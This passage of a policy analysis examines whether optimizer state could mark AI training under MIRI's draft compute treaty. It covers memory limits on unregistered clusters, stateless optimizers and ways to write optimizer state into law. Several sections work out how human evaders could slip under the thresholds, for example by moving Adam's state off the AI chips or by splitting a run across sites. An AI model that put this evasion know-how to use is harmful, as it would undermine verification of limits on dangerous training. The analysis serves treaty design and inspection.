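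When a developer divides the optimizer state among the chips, leaving Adam frees less memory per chip on a larger cluster. *Kimi K2.5*, a web page about Moonshot's later model of that name, quotes a technical report in which Moonshot says it divides the state this way and can train on any multiple of 32 servers. With eight chips per server, the smallest cluster has 256 chips, and Adam's moments for a model with 1.04 trillion parameters would take up 32.5 of each chip's 80 gigabytes. Muon would free half of that, and a stateless optimizer all of it. On 10,240 chips, the moments would take up only 0.8 gigabytes per chip, so removing them would free about 1% of each chip's memory.

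Developers need thousands of chips for a large run, whichever optimizer they use. Fourteen H100s can barely hold a 70-billion-parameter model with AdamW, and they would take 57 years to perform 10^25 operations. Saving memory therefore helps most in small clusters and fairly small runs.

Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. The optimizer keeps state for every weight, but the amount of computation depends only on the weights active for each token. Kimi K2 has 32 times as many weights as it uses for each token, so its optimizer state is very large relative to its computation. This may be one reason developers of such models have been among the first to drop Adam's second moment.

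### How far each method has been tested

The next table gives the largest published run found for each type of optimizer and compares it with a run of 10^25 operations.

| Optimizer | Largest run | Operations | 10^25 is larger by a factor of | Adam run for comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muon | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | About 10^25 | 1 | None published |
| AdamW with 16-bit moments | DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 | None published |
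| GaLore | 7 billion parameters | 2 × 10^22 | 500 | 8-bit Adam, about equal |
| SCALE | 7 billion parameters | 4 × 10^21 | 2,500 | None |
| SinkGD, with Adam on some layers | 1.3 billion parameters | 10^20 | 100,000 | Yes, but probably poorly tuned |
| Plain gradient descent, tiny batches | 1.3 billion parameters | 8 × 10^19 | 125,000 | Yes, with GPT-3 settings |

Kimi K3 has more parameters than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but Moonshot's announcement doesn't give enough information to estimate how many operations its training used. The gap to the largest closed models is even larger, since outside estimates put some of them above 10^26 operations. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) extends optimizer testing to models with 72 billion parameters and up to 3 trillion training tokens, but both Muon and SOAP keep state.

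The table covers pretraining only. In reinforcement learning, plain gradient descent has matched AdamW on models with up to 8 billion parameters, so developers may already lose almost nothing by dropping the state there. Wen and colleagues note that pretraining accounted for more than 95% of the cost of DeepSeek-V3. Developers have probably spent a larger share on reinforcement learning since then, which would make this exception more important.

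Developers with big clusters have had little reason to try training without optimizer state, because removing the last of it gains them almost nothing. The lack of large stateless runs therefore doesn't show that they would fail. An agreement that treated optimizer state as a sign of training would give these developers a reason to try.

An evader couldn't safely jump from 10^20 operations to 10^25, because new problems can appear as runs grow, as Moonshot found with Muon at 53 billion parameters. A careful developer might first try the method at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations. These trials would add only 11% to the computation, or about $1.5 million. But under MIRI's draft, they would fall in the range where training needs approval or is banned, so an evader would have to hide them too, unless someone had published the results before the agreement began.

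## Memory limits on unregistered clusters and their dependence on the optimizer

MIRI's draft agreement would require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips. The requirement doesn't mention optimizer state, but the optimizer affects how many bytes each parameter takes up, and therefore how large a model fits below the limit. The largest model has about 80 to 90 billion parameters with ordinary Adam, but could have 320 billion with plain gradient descent. A limit low enough to prevent that would cover single servers that the proposal is meant to exempt.

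### The definition and its amendment

The draft requires owners to register any set of chips that qualifies as a "covered chip cluster". The earlier wording, which appears on the website of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, covers any cluster with "aggregate effective computing capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on a task together. Scher and colleagues give several examples, including every supercomputer and a set of three eight-chip H100 servers in one building.

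In April 2026 MIRI added the words "or accelerator memory" after "computing capacity". Accelerator memory is the memory on the AI chips, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of it. The old wording already covered small clusters that train a model together, by treating them as one large cluster. But MIRI worried that the owner of a small cluster could deny that it was part of anything larger, and that inspectors might be unable to prove otherwise.

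Memory matters in this kind of training because each site usually holds a complete copy of the model and everything needed to train it. If the limit covered only computing power, an evader could choose chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. The table shows how the amendment changes this. Rahman gives the figures for the compute limit, and the last two columns are an original calculation.

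| Chip | Most chips under the compute limit | Their memory | Most chips under both limits | Their computing power, in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100, 80 GB | 50 | 4,000 GB | 16 | 5.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 26 | 3,328 GB | 10 | 6.1 |
| Google TPU v5p | 34 | 3,230 GB | 13 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia GH200, 144 GB | 16 | 2,304 GB | 8 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB | 16 | 16.0 |
| Google TPU v6e | 17 | 544 GB | 17 | 15.8 |

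The memory limit at least halves the computing power of an unregistered cluster built from any of the first four chips, whatever optimizer it runs. It changes nothing for the H100, because 16 H100s reach both limits at once. The amendment therefore removes the advantage of chips with unusually large memories, but an evader can still have 16 H100s at each site.

### The predicted effect

In Rahman's simulator, the drop from 240 billion to about 91 billion parameters per cluster makes an evader's training less efficient. The evader could still put any amount of computation into the smaller model, but would have to train it on more text than is efficient for its size. At six operations per parameter per token, 10^25 operations are enough to train a 240-billion-parameter model on 6.9 trillion tokens, or 29 per parameter. The same computation would train the 91-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion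 tokens, or about 200 per parameter. That is about ten times the most efficient ratio, so much of the extra computation would be wasted.

The waste is smaller if the evader wants to use the model heavily, because small models are cheaper to run. Developers often train small models on extra text for this reason. An evader could also split a larger model across several clusters, but that makes training less efficient in other ways.

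Rahman estimates that the limit would force an evader to use about five times as many clusters for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10^25-operation run by roughly half. MIRI's announcement of the amendment had said the cost would nearly double. The paper puts the hardware for such a run at about $31 million without the limit, so the increase would be around $15 million. These numbers are rough because the simulator's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, which Rahman extrapolates to much larger networks.

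Rahman rates the limit as moderately effective against both states and other evaders, and says it would make evasion more expensive and easier to notice. Using more sites requires more purchases and more staff, any of whom might report the operation.

### The bytes behind the 91 billion

The paper doesn't state how many bytes per parameter the simulator assumes, but its examples are enough to calculate it. The last column below shows each cluster's memory divided by the size of the model it holds.

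| Cluster | Number format | Memory | Model | Bytes per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 A100s | 16-bit | 4,000 GB | 250 billion | 16.0 |
| 16 GH200s | 8-bit | 2,304 GB | 160 billion | 14.4 |
| 16 H100s | 8-bit | 1,280 GB | 91 billion | 14.1 |

Adam in mixed precision normally takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 14 if the working weight and the gradient take one byte each instead of two. At 14 bytes, the GH200s would hold 165 billion parameters and the H100s 91.4 billion, which match Rahman's figures when rounded to two digits. The simulator therefore very probably assumes Adam with its full state and master weights. This leaves no memory for activations, so the real maximum would be somewhat lower.

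The drop from 240 billion to 91 billion parameters also involves a change in number format. Rahman lists the A100 only with 16-bit arithmetic, whereas the H100 can also use 8-bit. At 16 bytes per parameter in both cases, the drop would be from 250 billion to 80 billion.

Fourteen bytes per parameter is a realistic figure, although ordinary software settings can change it. According to *Memory*, a case study of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek combined 16-bit moments with 32-bit master weights and gradients. With 16-bit working weights, that comes to 14 bytes. NVIDIA's *Distributed Optimizer* gives 16, 18 or 20 bytes for the company's training software when every chip keeps a full copy of the state, depending on the formats of the weights and gradients. At 20 bytes, the largest model under the limit would have only 64 billion parameters.

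### The same limit with other optimizers

The next table is an original calculation that ignores activations. The third column gives the size of the largest model that fits in 1,280 gigabytes, which is 1,280 gigabytes divided by the bytes per parameter. The fourth gives the number of operations needed to train that model on 20 tokens per parameter, and the last gives the memory limit that would keep the largest model at 91 billion parameters.

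| Bytes per parameter | Example | Largest model under 1,280 GB | Operations at 20 tokens per parameter | Limit needed for 91 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | Adam, mixed precision | 80 billion | 8 × 10^23 | 1,456 GB |
| 14 | Adam, 8-bit weights and gradients | 91 billion | 10^24 | About 1,280 GB |
| 12 | Muon or Lion | 107 billion | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1,092 GB |
| 8 | Plain gradient descent with master weights | 160 billion | 3 × 10^24 | 728 GB |
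| 7 | Adam with compressed state and master weights | 183 billion | 4 × 10^24 | 637 GB |
| 4 | Plain gradient descent, 16-bit only | 320 billion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 364 GB |

At 14 bytes per parameter, the largest model that fits on an unregistered cluster is the right size for a run of 10^24 operations, which is where the draft's ban on training begins. Larger runs would have to train it on more data than is optimal, so the memory limit starts to make training less efficient at about the point where training becomes illegal. At 4 bytes, this would not happen until 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The difference is large because the optimal amount of computation grows with the square of the model's size. For example, reducing 16 bytes to 4 makes room for a model four times larger, which suits a run 16 times larger.

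A run of 10^25 operations would then no longer be overtrained. If the lighter optimizer trained models as well as Adam does, most of the extra cost and extra clusters that Rahman predicts would disappear.

If a training method needs only 4 bytes per parameter, the drafters would have to lower the limit to 364 gigabytes, enough for four H100s, to keep the largest model at 91 billion parameters. But Rahman wants to leave standard servers with eight H100s unregistered, along with research workstations that contain four to eight chips, and such a server has 640 gigabytes. A 640-gigabyte limit keeps the largest model at 91 billion parameters only if training takes at least 7 bytes per parameter. Plain gradient descent with master weights takes 8, and the compressed version of Adam from Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues takes 7. With a 4-byte method, the same limit would allow 160 billion parameters.

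### What counts as memory

An evader might not need to change optimizers, because the definition counts only accelerator memory. Adam's moments and master weights can be stored in a server's ordinary memory, as in the offloading systems described earlier. The AI chips then need at most 4 bytes per parameter for 16-bit weights and gradients, so the limit would again allow about 320 billion parameters, this time with Adam's full state. Offloading could slow the training.

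The drafters could close this gap by counting all the memory in a server. But Yuan and colleagues' machine had 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory and only one AI chip, an H200, and it would exceed a combined limit of 1,280 gigabytes. A much higher limit might exempt such servers, but it would also allow unregistered clusters to train larger models.

The definition also leaves unclear whether memory on graphics cards counts toward the limit. Rahman expects rendering farms to stay below it because their cards use ordinary graphics memory instead of the high-bandwidth memory on AI chips. But the definition uses the term "accelerator memory", which could include both. If it does, a farm with 54 cards of 24 gigabytes each would exceed the limit of 1,280 gigabytes. One sentence in Rahman's paper sets the registration threshold at 4,000 gigabytes, but this looks like a mistake, since the paper's recommendation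 and MIRI's amended text both use 1,280.

Some honest owners would have to register because of memory alone. Two servers with eight H200s each have no more computing power than 16 H100s, but they have 2,256 gigabytes of accelerator memory.

### Why a lighter optimizer might not help much

The limit on computing power does not depend on the optimizer. In the two years that 16 H100s need to reach 10^24 operations, they could train a 320-billion-parameter model on about 520 billion tokens. That is fewer than two tokens per parameter, far too few to make good use of the model's size. An evader with one cluster would therefore gain almost nothing from an optimizer that uses less memory. Such an optimizer matters only when many clusters train one model, and the evader would still have to obtain and hide enough chips for the whole run.

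Optimizers that store less state may also learn less from the same computation. Muon has worked in very large runs, but it raises the maximum model size only from 80 billion to 107 billion parameters when the weights and gradients take 16 bits each. There is much less evidence for the 4-byte row. The largest model that researchers have trained from scratch with almost no optimizer state had 7 billion parameters. A model with 320 billion would be about 45 times that size, and it would also have to train without master weights.

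Rahman's figures suggest how inefficient a stateless optimizer could be before an evader would do better with Adam. In the simulator, using 10^25 operations to overtrain a 91-billion-parameter model is only 45% to 54% as effective as using them to train a model of the best size. A stateless optimizer that needed twice as much computation as Adam would be about as inefficient, so the evader would gain little by switching, but one that needed only 30% more would be clearly better than Adam under the memory limit. The overtraining penalty grows for larger runs, so an evader could then accept a less efficient optimizer.

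Distributed training can also use extra memory to reduce the data sent between sites. A program can compress each update, store the part that the compression left out, and add it to the next update. This leftover is one number per parameter, so it counts as optimizer state even if the optimizer itself keeps none. Rahman's figure of 14 bytes per parameter appears not to include it. Storing it on the AI chips in 16 bits would raise the 4-byte method to 6 bytes and reduce the largest model from 320 billion parameters to 213 billion. A larger model also has larger updates to exchange. The simulator would have to include both effects to estimate how much an evader could gain.

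### Lowering the limit later

The drafters expect to revise their numbers. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit on computing power might have to fall to eight H100s, a level that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats as clearly safe. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that a memory limit might be enough to deal with distributed training. If it isn't, governments could reduce the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, but Barnett warns that this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find.

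Under the draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower the limit on cluster size immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would expire after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. But the draft gives countries 120 days to find and register their clusters when the agreement begins. If finding and registering clusters under a lower limit took as long, an emergency change without the council's approval would expire before most newly covered owners had registered. An evader who already had an optimizer that uses less memory could switch to it much sooner.

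Controls on research could give the technical body more warning. The draft restricts work on training methods that would greatly reduce the computing resources needed for dangerous AI, and on methods designed specifically to evade the thresholds. It also allows only approved techniques, which would include optimizers, in training runs above 10^22 operations. These rules could slow the development of new optimizers, but plain gradient descent, compressed Adam and several nearly stateless methods are already public.

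Publishing the assumed bytes per parameter alongside the limit would help the technical body test lighter methods at increasing sizes and recalculate the limit when one of them worked. The body could also decide in advance how to respond once a method needed fewer than 7 bytes per parameter, either by accepting larger unregistered models or by starting to register single servers.

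## Writing optimizer state into a legal rule

No AI law appears to mention optimizer state. Laws in the European Union, California and New York count the operations used to train a model, and MIRI's draft agreement defines training by what happens to the weights, so all of them cover training with any optimizer. If a treaty defined training partly by optimizer state, operators could escape it by switching to an optimizer that keeps none. Switching would weaken the treaty much less if it used optimizer state only as evidence or required operators to declare it.

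### How existing texts define training

The draft by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", whether by gradients or by any other search or learning method. This covers pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It would also cover a program that changed the weights at random and kept the changes that helped, even though such a program needs neither gradients nor optimizer state.

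The drafters also took care over how to count operations. An operator must count every operation, whatever its number format, or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever total is higher. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic therefore doesn't lower the total. A rule that measured optimizer state in bytes would need a similar safeguard, because storing Adam's two averages in 8 bits instead of 32 shrinks them by three-quarters.

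The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones if training it took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The count includes any computation that contributes directly to changing the weights, and any used to generate private synthetic training data. It excludes activations recomputed to save memory. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true total.

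California's *SB 53* (2025) sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same wording to count operations. Its original version also required that the computation cost more than $100 million, and it covered models made by distillation (training one model to imitate another). The law firm Cooley, in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), reports that the amended version dropped both the cost requirement and the distillation provision. This makes the test simpler, but a distilled model that took fewer than 10^26 operations now falls outside the law.

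*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing inference, finds that no existing threshold imposes a duty on inference. These laws therefore depend on the boundary between training and inference, as the draft treaty does. They can work without a physical sign of training because they rely on developers to count their own operations, but rival states would not accept each other's counts so easily.

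Some legal definitions come close to covering optimizer state by accident. California defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Adam's averages arguably meet the first condition but not the second, so they are not model weights under that law. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule*, an export rule from January 2025, was less clear. It controlled the "parameters" of models that took at least 10^26 operations to train. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, summarises the term as any value learned during training, such as weights and biases. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the term covers Adam's averages, which training produces but the finished model never uses. The rule is now defunct, and the question would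 have mattered only to someone who exported optimizer state without the weights.

A definition based on changing weights can also have gaps. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. On a strict reading, that might not cover training an adapter, which adds new weights and leaves the original ones frozen. The draft treaty's wording covers adapters more clearly, since an adapter's weights become part of the AI's parameters.

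The one definition that names optimizer state is a voluntary standard from the Open Source Initiative, which decides what counts as open-source software. The standard requires developers of open-source AI to release the model's parameters, and suggests that these might include checkpoints from the middle of training and the "final optimizer state". Releasing optimizer state helps other people continue the training, but it also means that someone can have Adam's averages without having trained anything.

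### Optimizer state as part of the definition

An agreement could use optimizer state in its definition of training, as grounds for a presumption, or as something operators have to declare. The three rules below are original drafts, written to compare these options. They don't count master weights as optimizer state. The first rule changes the definition:

> Training is any process that changes an AI's weights and keeps optimizer state from one change to the next.

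The burden of proof would fall entirely on the inspector, who would have to show both that the weights changed and that the program kept optimizer state. Scher and colleagues' definition requires proof only that a process was optimizing the weights, so adding the optimizer state condition makes every violation harder to prove, even when the operator uses Adam. The operator could clear the memory and delete the checkpoints before a visit. The inspector might still have power records and two different versions of the weights, but these would no longer be enough to prove a violation.

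The drafters would also have to decide how much state counts. Taken literally, the rule could cover almost all training, because even plain gradient descent usually keeps a count of its steps to lower the learning rate on schedule. Requiring at least one number per weight would be a clearer threshold, but it would exempt GaLore, which keeps about 0.7 numbers per weight. GaLore's largest run would need approval under the draft treaty, but under this definition it would not count as training. A lower threshold would exempt fewer methods, but APOLLO keeps only 0.2 numbers per weight and SCALE 0.02.

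One advantage of the rule is that it never treats a stored file as training. An old checkpoint contains optimizer state, but nothing is changing its weights.

### Optimizer state as grounds for a presumption

> If inspectors find optimizer state at a site that its operator declared for inference, they may presume that the operator trained a model there, unless the operator shows otherwise. The absence of optimizer state does not prove that no training took place.

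Under this rule, the inspector has to prove only that the data is optimizer state and that it was at the site. The operator then has to explain it. The EU's threshold is similar because developers may contest the presumption about their model, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The draft treaty also requires the parties to presume that anyone developing AI without authorization and beyond the treaty's limits is aiming for superintelligence, but that clause doesn't mention any way to rebut the presumption.

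An honest operator could have optimizer state for several reasons. It might come from a checkpoint that the operator registered when the agreement began, or from a public release that meets the Open Source Initiative's standard. The inspector could check either explanation by comparing hashes. The state might also belong to a cloud company's customer, so the rule should let the company pass the burden of explanation to that customer.

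Inspectors would find it harder to check a claim that the state came from a small, permitted run, because optimizer state looks much the same after seven hours of training as after a month. The presumption could therefore cover the amount of training too. Inspectors would assume that the chips had been training since the last reliable check, unless the operator's records showed otherwise. If each H100 sustains 400 trillion operations per second, the assumed total for 1,000 of them would reach 10^22 operations, where the draft treaty begins to require approval, after about seven hours. It would reach 10^24 operations, where the draft's ban begins, after about 29 days.

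The presumption would put a heavy burden on the operator, who might have to account for every chip-hour. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) lists the unequal burden of proof for negative claims among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements. An operator who has to prove that no large training run took place would face that burden. But the draft treaty already puts much of it on operators at registered sites. If its technical body can't get enough assurance about what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. The presumption would mainly give inspectors a specific reason to demand records.

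The presumption's value depends on how many honest sites hold optimizer state. Suppose that 1% of the sites declared for inference are secretly training with Adam, and that 10% of the honest sites hold old checkpoints. If inspectors find optimizer state at a site, the chance that it is secretly training is about 9%. If operators register their old checkpoints, so that only 0.1% of honest sites hold unexplained state, the chance rises to 91%. These percentages are invented, but they show that without a register, most operators accused under the presumption would be honest.

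In the same example, if half of the secret trainers switch to an optimizer that keeps no state, unexplained state still means an 83% chance of secret training. The presumption remains reasonable when inspectors find such state, but they now miss half of the evaders.

### A duty to declare the optimizer

> Before using a covered chip cluster, the operator declares what it will run. For training, the declaration names the optimizer and gives the size, number format and location of the weights, gradients and optimizer state. Inspectors investigate any departure from the declaration.

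The operator has to make an accurate declaration and explain any departure from it. The inspector only has to show a mismatch, not prove its cause. The rule allows an operator to use an unusual optimizer as long as it doesn't lie about it.

The draft treaty already requires most of this information for runs above 10^22 operations. Before such a run starts, the developer must hand over all the training code, including the optimizer, and an estimate of total operations. The technical body approves a set of small changes in advance, and the developer must report any of them that it makes. The new rule would add figures for memory and require operators of inference sites to declare that they keep no optimizer state, apart from any registered checkpoints.

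The declaration must give a separate figure for each kind of data, because models of different sizes can need the same total memory. A 70-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW in mixed precision needs 1,120 gigabytes before activations. The same memory would hold a 140-billion-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent and master weights, so an operator could declare the smaller model and train the larger one without changing the total.

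If inspectors allowed a 30% error, as the European Commission does for operation counts, an operator could declare AdamW but use Muon, because that reduces the total by only 25%. Inspectors would be much more likely to notice the change if they measured the optimizer state alone, which would be about half the declared size.

Under this rule, an operator who declares inference but trains a model has made a false declaration. Inspectors can prove the violation with any evidence of training, even if they find no optimizer state. The rule can't reveal a training run that the operator hides completely.

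### The three rules in six cases

The table assumes that each case occurs at a site the operator declared for inference. It also assumes, optimistically, that inspectors can find and read any optimizer state there. The second column shows whether anyone is changing the weights, which is the draft treaty's test.

| Case | Are weights changing? | Part of the definition | Presumption | Duty to declare |
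| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining with Adam | Yes | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Pretraining without optimizer state | Yes | Misses it, and makes it legal | Misses it | Covers it, but inspectors need other evidence |
| Tuning an adapter with Adam | Yes | Catches it, unless the rule sets a minimum size | Catches it, but the small state hides how much training took place | Catches it |
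| Reinforcement learning with plain gradient descent | Yes | Misses it, and makes it legal | Misses it | Covers it, but inspectors need other evidence |
| Stored checkpoint that nobody resumed | No | Rightly ignores it | Wrongly catches it until the operator explains | Wrongly catches it if the operator forgot to register it |
| Inference with a full key-value cache | No | Rightly ignores it | Rightly ignores it | May prompt a needless investigation if the cache is larger than declared |

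The draft treaty's definition already classifies all six cases correctly. It is hard to prove which case an inspector is looking at, and adding optimizer state to the definition does not make this easier.

All three rules have trouble with the two stateless cases, but only the rule that includes optimizer state in the definition gives an operator who pretrains without it a complete defence. Under the other two, the run still counts as training, and inspectors could try to prove it from changed weights or from power readings, which probably depend little on the optimizer.

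Reinforcement learning is the more urgent of the two cases, because plain gradient descent has already matched AdamW there. Those experiments kept 32-bit master weights. A rule that counted master weights as optimizer state would cover this training in its usual form, though an operator could then switch to 16-bit weights with stochastic rounding to avoid the rule. It would also create a new kind of false alarm, because someone might store a model in 32 bits for ordinary reasons.

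A minimum size for optimizer state could exempt adapters altogether. A rank-16 adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model has only 1.7 gigabytes of optimizer state, however long the operator trains it, so it would fall below a 10-gigabyte threshold meant to exclude trivial cases.

### Arguments for naming it

SB 53 includes useful criteria for judging legal definitions. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition applies to them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

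Developers can predict whether a rule based on optimizer state will apply to them, because they choose the optimizer before the run and can calculate the size of its state from the number of weights. The rule is harder to state simply, because drafters have to settle whether master weights, step counts and very small states count as optimizer state. Outsiders can verify that a program keeps optimizer state only if they can read the memory and the operator has not encrypted or disguised the data.

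A better argument for using optimizer state as a marker is that inference doesn't need it. High power draw, full memory and fast connections between chips all have legitimate uses at an inference site. An operator who stores optimizer state, however, has to explain why the site keeps data that its declared work never reads. Few good explanations exist, and inspectors could check most of them quickly against a register of old checkpoints.

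This supports the presumption and the duty to declare, but not the definition, because inference never needing optimizer state doesn't imply that training always needs it.

### Arguments against naming it

Optimizer state is a by-product of one way of training and is not itself dangerous. The agreement is meant to limit the capabilities of the finished model, and two equally capable models could come from runs with very different amounts of state.

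Scher and colleagues don't limit their definition of AI to machine learning, because researchers might then develop other approaches that technically fell outside the treaty. Optimizer state is a much narrower target, and alternatives to Adam already exist. A rule that named Adam's two averages would already be out of date, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash keeps almost no second moments.

If a rule includes optimizer state in its definition of training, an operator could make a run of 10^25 operations legal by switching to a stateless optimizer. Even if the switch doubled the computation, it would add only about $14 million to the cost. Honest developers would have the same incentive as evaders, because they could avoid the approval process without breaking any rule. They could also openly fund and publish the research that made stateless training work at larger sizes.

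Under the presumption, a secret run remains illegal, and changing optimizers removes only one kind of evidence. An evader might find that worthwhile, but honest developers would gain nothing because their runs would need approval anyway. Under the duty to declare, a run with a stateless optimizer gets the same scrutiny as any other. The duty could slightly discourage developers from switching to such an optimizer if inspectors looked more closely at unfamiliar ones.

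### Restricting which optimizers developers may use

Scher and colleagues' draft partly addresses the problem of replacement with a whitelist of approved methods for training runs above 10^22 operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check the code against the list and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. Under the draft, a new, unlisted method would count as evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

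The draft doesn't include its list of approved optimizers. To keep optimizer state useful as a marker, a technical body could approve only optimizers that store at least one number for nearly every weight, such as AdamW and Muon. This would probably slow honest developers very little, because no optimizer in Wen and colleagues' comparison was much faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The list also wouldn't affect people training on one or two chips, whose runs would rarely reach 10^22 operations.

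A fixed list could still delay a run already under way. When Moonshot scaled up Muon, it had to invent a way to stop attention scores from growing too large. Under the draft, a developer who needed such a fix would have to wait for approval unless the technical body had already allowed it. An earlier version of *Article IV*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, has no whitelist and lets a run begin if the technical body hasn't responded within 30 days. The later version gives inspectors more control but sets no such deadline.

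The main weakness of a whitelist is that it works only for declared runs. Inspectors hardly need optimizer state as a sign of training in those runs, because the developer has already given them the code. They need it more for secret runs, which can use any optimizer, including ones not on the list.

### Restricting research on optimizers

Controls on research could also affect secret runs, by making it less likely that a good stateless optimizer exists. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they argue that a limit on operations would otherwise become less effective. They cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability have fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in three years a run of about 4 × 10^22 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 today.

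The draft's research controls may not cover stateless optimizers. The controls apply to training methods that greatly raise capabilities, save computational resources or evade the treaty's thresholds. If "resources" means operations, an optimizer that matched Adam with less memory would do none of these, because the thresholds also count operations. If an agreement relied on optimizer state, its drafters would have to add to the controls methods designed to avoid keeping that state.

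The earlier wording is much broader. *Article VIII* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that makes AI development more efficient, and *Article II* of the same version lists optimizers among those methods. Article VIII also restricts training methods for consumer hardware. Together, these provisions could cover most memory-saving optimizers, including GaLore.

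That would seriously harm ordinary research. Universities and small companies use such methods because they can't afford large clusters. Both versions let the technical body ban restricted research, and nobody could then fund, teach or publish it. The later draft exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, but an optimizer is rarely specific to one application. The same optimizer can train a network that reads X-rays or a general-purpose chatbot.

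Enforcement would also be difficult because early tests of an optimizer need so little compute. Training a 130-million-parameter model on 2.6 billion tokens, as Glentis and colleagues did, takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, or 1/5,000 of the level at which the draft requires approval. One H100 could do it in about an hour and a half. Inspectors would have to monitor researchers instead of chips, and the draft suggests interviews, checks on where researchers work, and auditors inside some organisations.

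Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and believe only hundreds of people are critical. But optimizer research doesn't require a job at one of those companies. They also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and that millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Many of them could test a new update rule on a small model, though far fewer could make it work in a run of 10^24 operations.

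The draft lets the technical body class restricted research as "controlled" instead of banning it. Controlled research may continue as long as governments monitor it and share it with the body. This would suit optimizer research better than a ban, because inspectors need to know how well stateless methods work at each size to decide how much they can infer from finding no optimizer state. They can't learn that if nobody is allowed to run the experiments.
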